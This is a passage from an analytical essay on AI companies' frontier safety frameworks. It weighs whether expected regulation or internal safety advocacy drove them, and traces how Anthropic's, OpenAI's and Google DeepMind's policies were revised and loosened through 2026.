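The theory that companies wrote frameworks to prevent binding rules fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, though the evidence about OpenAI's framework is indirect. OpenAI lobbied EU officials in 2022, before it had a framework, so the lobbying shows only that the company was willing to resist binding rules. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047 without mentioning its Preparedness Framework, which it probably would have cited if it had written the framework to prevent laws.

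OpenAI's requests in 2025 fit the theory better. In its March proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it suggested a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. In exchange for joining, companies would be protected from state laws on the security of frontier models through federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law on the same subject.

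In August, with SB 53 before the California legislature, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom. It recommended that California treat developers as meeting the state's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already done both, so it would have had little or nothing new to do. It said it wanted to avoid duplicate and inconsistent rules, which are a real problem for a company that operates in fifty states. But if California had accepted the proposal, it would have given up most of its power to set requirements.

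In both cases OpenAI offered existing commitments as a substitute for a state law, much as the factories in the example offer their 40 tons. However, those commitments were agreements with governments, not the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's conduct in 2025 is also weak evidence of what it intended in December 2023, when the political climate was very different and it had recently asked Congress to require licenses.

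Anthropic took the other side that year. Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by a vote of 99 to 1. Anthropic later gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favors AI regulation and opposes political groups backed by OpenAI's investors, according to Fortune (2025). The investors' donations are not evidence of what OpenAI itself wanted. Anthropic's own 2026 draft bill would have overridden some state laws, so the two companies disagreed partly about what a federal law would have to contain before it could replace state laws.

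### Timing and the threat of a law

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon said much less about what their frameworks were for. If companies publish frameworks to prevent laws, they should do so when laws seem likely, but these three published theirs in February 2025, when the threat of an American law was lower than it had been for more than a year. President Trump had revoked the executive order less than a month earlier, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 about four months earlier. The EU's rules were still on their way, but the promise the companies had made at Seoul explains the date much better than a wish to prevent legislation in Congress or California.

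The theory also predicts that companies will do less once the threat of regulation has passed. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause looks like an example, because the company named "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one of its reasons. Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, disputes that reading. He wrote that the change came mainly from flaws in the original design, not from a recent discovery that strong regulation was unlikely. Both explanations may be partly right, because one flaw in the design was that Anthropic had created the higher safety levels in the hope that governments would help to meet them, and governments did not act.

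### The bills of December 2026

By late 2026 federal legislation was a serious prospect again. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November and would take control in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Amodei published another essay on 30 November, which proposed five principles for AI legislation and warned that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) noted that he also advertised that Anthropic had voluntarily adopted some of his proposals. As in 2023, the company was offering its own practice as an example for the law.

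*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in Transformer, describes three major proposals then before Congress or in draft. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Distinctive terms |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
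| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | One Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

These proposals test the companies' intentions better than SB 53 did, because they go well beyond existing frameworks. They also include measures the companies once requested. Approval before release resembles the licensing Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023, and Anthropic called liability the core of its own plan in 2024. But none of the three would override stronger state laws, although OpenAI asked the federal government to do so in 2025 and Anthropic's draft would have done so in part.

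## Regulation and internal safety advocacy as causes

In 2023, many of the people who knew what to put in a safety framework worked at a few AI companies and at nonprofits such as ARC Evals, and they wanted such policies whether or not a law was coming. Their advocacy is the main alternative to expected regulation as an explanation for the frameworks, but both could have contributed, since a company with political reasons to publish a framework could still need people who knew how to write one. Companies also copied one another. Different causes may explain why the frameworks exist, when they appeared and what they say.

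### The people behind the early frameworks

ARC Evals set out its idea in full a week after Anthropic published the RSP. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five things that a good policy should cover: the capabilities a developer can't yet handle safely, its protections, its tests, its response if capabilities exceed what its protections can handle, and accountability. Anthropic's RSP covers all five. ARC Evals credited Paul Christiano with much of the design and described such policies as "a first step safety-concerned labs could take themselves", not as something it had designed for policymakers. It edited the paragraph containing that description a month later, after readers worried that the paragraph seemed to offer the policies as a substitute for regulation, so the wording is partly a reply to critics.

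In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Amodei confirmed that the Alignment Research Center had first suggested responsible scaling policies, before he and a co-founder spent three months on Anthropic's version. The center also influenced the details, as Anthropic (2023) developed its tests for autonomous replication in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. The White House commitments on autonomous replication probably followed the experts' work, since the center had already tested GPT-4 for it.

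OpenAI's Preparedness team wrote most of its framework. Madry (2023) described the team's role in *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk to researchers nine days before the framework came out. He said one existing team dealt with people misusing OpenAI's own products and another with AI systems that might turn against people, while his team would track what bad actors could do with AI as it improved. He also said the whole company had helped shape the part of the framework about who makes decisions, and that the advisory group would include product and research staff.

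Madry did not mention any law or government in that talk, but OpenAI's public announcement of his team in October began with the White House commitments and the upcoming UK summit. Both accounts may be true, though each suited its audience.

In May 2023, Google DeepMind staff led *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper arguing that developers must be able to detect dangerous capabilities and should use evaluation results in decisions about training, deployment and security. A year later, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that its framework built on its research into evaluating critical capabilities.

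### Seven companies under the same pressure

The May 2023 paper had contributors from universities, nonprofits, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those three companies were also the only ones to publish detailed frameworks before the Seoul summit.

Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft had accepted the same White House commitments and received the same British request, but they published no framework for severe risks before 2025. Having staff who already worked on dangerous capabilities explains this difference much better than pressure that all seven companies faced, although the other three might not have published frameworks without that pressure.

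If three of the seven companies had published at random, there would have been a one in 35 chance of getting these three. This figure overstates the strength of the evidence because it depends on picking out one paper after the fact and treats the companies' decisions as independent, although they read one another's policies. The three were also the leading developers, so they could expect to reach a dangerous capability first and to be the first target of any regulator. Their lead might therefore explain both their research and their frameworks. Microsoft also fits the advocacy explanation poorly. One of its staff helped write "Frontier AI Regulation", and it shared a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, but it did not publish a framework until February 2025.

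The Seoul commitments are better evidence of what outside pressure could do. Of the thirteen original signatories without a framework, seven published one by the Paris summit or shortly afterward, and six never did. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign, are missing from METR's list of companies with frameworks. A signed promise with a date seems to have mattered a great deal for companies that had not acted on their own, though only about half of them followed through.

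Even that is uncertain, because with only thirteen companies, two different decisions would have moved the success rate from 54 percent to 38 or 69 percent. The signatories also chose to sign, and companies willing to promise a framework were probably more willing than most to write one. It also isn't obvious what separates the companies that published from those that didn't. IBM and Samsung could say that they weren't building frontier models, but Cohere, which could have said much the same, published anyway, while Mistral, which was building large general models, did not.

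Experts also contributed to the late frameworks. Amazon thanked METR for feedback, and SaferAI helped write G42's document. The deadline gave these companies a reason to ask for help, and the nonprofits had worked on the subject long enough to provide it.

### Copying and common sources

OpenAI's update for the UK summit contains an unusually clear sign that the company was reacting to a competitor. In it, OpenAI explained that it would not use the competitor's name, Responsible Scaling Policy, for its own policy because better algorithms can make a model's capabilities jump without much increase in scale. OpenAI would have had little need to explain this unless it expected readers to see the two policies as the same kind of document.

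Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to "the broader conversation on Responsible Capability Scaling", a term that comes from the British government. It lists the core parts of that approach: identify dangerous capability levels, detect when a model reaches them, plan safeguards in advance, and involve outsiders where appropriate. The first three closely match what ARC Evals recommended in September 2023. Williams and Freund write that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

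Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months" of the RSP. Google DeepMind took eight months and could also draw on its own research and the British guidance, so its framework cannot be attributed to the RSP alone.

The advocates had hoped for this copying. METR thought it realistic that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and that outsiders would then compare the policies and push for better ones. Amodei called this process a "race to the top". Once ARC Evals had persuaded one company, its ideas could spread to others whose own staff might never have proposed them. Much of the apparent imitation in the frameworks' content is therefore an indirect result of advocacy.

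For a similar reason, expected regulation is hard to separate from advocacy. ARC Evals wrote that it had been consulting with "several parties" about these policies. Its footnote to that phrase cites a California senator's press release, a speech by Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, and Anthropic's announcement. So some of the government proposals that Anthropic credited in its RSP already contained ideas from the people advising Anthropic.

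The threat of regulation may also have been weaker than the number of announcements suggests. Amodei later recalled that it had been hard to convince most policymakers and companies that anything but a hands-off approach made sense. He was explaining his own company's earlier caution, but the legislative record up to 2025 mostly supports him. The case that experts shaped the frameworks' content is therefore strong. Governments clearly influenced when the latecomers acted, and the British request probably affected when OpenAI described its plans. It is less clear that governments affected Anthropic's timing.

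### Revisions before and after January 2025

American regulation became less likely after President Trump returned to office. If companies kept their commitments mainly because they expected regulation, the commitments should have weakened after that.

The frameworks did weaken. In April 2025, three months after the inauguration, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework and added a clause that let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. xAI softened several promises that August, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause.

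The timing of OpenAI's revision fits the theory, but the theory doesn't explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category. The revoked executive order had left persuasion out of its definition of dangerous models, and the EU code was about to cover manipulation, so a company worried about the next law would have kept the category. Outsiders had not lost interest in persuasion either. When OpenAI asked the public in 2023 to suggest catastrophic misuses of AI, roughly 70 percent of entrants emphasized persuasion, according to OpenAI.

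Anthropic's record is easier to follow because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a history of all its changes.

| Date | Version | Looser terms | Stricter or new terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Tests for improvements after training every six months, not three; no fixed sixfold buffer; early autonomous replication prompts more tests, not stronger safeguards | Threshold for AI research |
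| March 2025 | 2.1 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Threshold for helping state weapons programs |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | None |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | No implied pause | Regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| April–July 2026 | 3.1–3.4 | Unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, not to all staff with regular clearance | An independent trust can request outside reviews |

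The loosening began in October 2024, while Biden's executive order was in force and the presidential election was three weeks away. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 two weeks earlier, but Anthropic had probably drafted most of the new version of its framework by then. The company gave a practical reason for the change, saying that testing every three months had made teams run frequent tests at the expense of better ones.

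Anthropic's actions in May 2025 are harder to explain by this theory. That month the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, the most demanding it had yet applied, including filters that block dangerous requests about weapons. No American law required them, and Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. If fear of regulation had sustained the policy, this would have been a good time to drop it. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), from the same month, still described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

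The dates better fit a different explanation, that Anthropic revised commitments when they were about to become hard to keep. It stopped promising to define ASL-4 tests in advance less than two months before it activated ASL-3. It stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders under the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that the standard came into use. Anthropic justified the second change on technical grounds. It mainly feared that large numbers of people would get access to an unguarded model, and a way around a public model's safeguards was more likely to cause that than theft by an employee. This is plausible, and any company learns the most about a rule's flaws when it first has to apply it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it found a flaw or because the change was convenient.

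### Escape clauses

The commitments had also been conditional from the start. ARC Evals suggested an exception for developers with less careful competitors, which Campos attacked in 2023. The exception applied only after a developer had exhausted other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation.

Anthropic's first version was narrower. The company foresaw loosening the policy only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

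The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much easier to use. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised in that case to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. Competitors with weaker safeguards are common in the industry, whereas a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe is unlikely. OpenAI's clause of April 2025 covered a similar situation to Anthropic's second version, and OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment.

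So the exception for competitors had widened before American politics changed. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, stressed in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP and had always flagged that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not match them. He also conceded that people could easily have got the impression of a hard commitment. Williams and Freund put more of the blame on Anthropic, which they think gave that impression and failed to correct it. They have a point, since version 2.2 stated the public commitment in its first sentence and the exception in a footnote.

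### The end of the implied pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons as company commitments. It moved more demanding measures, including security strong enough to keep states from stealing a model's weights, to its recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic gave three reasons: ambiguous test results, an anti-regulatory political climate, and safeguards that would be very hard for one company to achieve. The last seems to have mattered most. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and says that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way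 to have the safeguards ready by then without a pause, possibly of several years, or a comparable sacrifice.

Competition made such a pause look worse. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do useful safety research. The old policy also gave the company an incentive to find reasons why a model hadn't quite crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had would impose enormous burdens on the company.

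In this argument, regulation mattered less as a threat than as a way to let Anthropic pause without losing ground, because a law could have made every developer stop at the same point. The government help that Anthropic had hoped for never came, which made its promises at the higher safety levels much harder to keep, even if fear of a law had never been the reason for making them. What Anthropic kept and dropped fits this account. If the political climate alone had driven the revision, the company could also have relaxed the ASL-3 safeguards, which cost money and annoyed customers.

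Under version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up in two situations. It will delay if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations but does not commit to one.

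Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favorably. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking that promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead. They still had reservations because Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress in most cases.

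They also pointed out that if competition is the real problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Four months later, Amodei partly answered this criticism by calling for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

Their other worry was that companies that had copied Anthropic's promises would follow it in backing away from them. Google has shown little sign of this so far. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published less than two months after Anthropic's revision, still begins with capability levels at which models need extra safeguards. But two months is a short time, and Google had never made as strong a promise to pause.

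### What law now keeps in place

American federal policy turned against regulation after January 2025, but law on safety frameworks grew over the same period. The EU code appeared that July, and California and New York passed their laws before the end of the year. Developers therefore had less reason to worry about federal regulation but more reason to worry about regulation from California or the EU. This makes the period a less clear test of whether expected regulation sustained the frameworks.

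These rules protect a framework's existence and basic structure much better than the strength of its promises. None of them limits how high a threshold can be or requires security against state attackers. Even with SB 53 in force, Anthropic could have made most of the changes in the table above, as long as it gave its reasons.

Anthropic handles its additional legal duties in separate documents and does not use SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in the RSP, but the new parts of the RSP resemble what the law requires. Williams and Freund note that the Risk Reports broadly match the quarterly information on catastrophic risk that companies must give California and the reports on each model that the EU code requires. Regulation and Anthropic's policy influenced each other, because Anthropic says it based its Roadmap's public but nonbinding goals on the transparency approach it had promoted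 to legislators.

Google DeepMind's wording has moved in the same direction. In 2024 the company described its framework as part of the conversation on "Responsible Capability Scaling". By April 2026 it was describing that conversation as one on "Frontier AI Safety and Security Frameworks". The EU code calls the document it requires a "Safety and Security Framework".

California law now requires large developers to have a safety framework, but anything beyond the legal minimum still depends on whether people inside the company want it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. California's legislature had dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 the year before.
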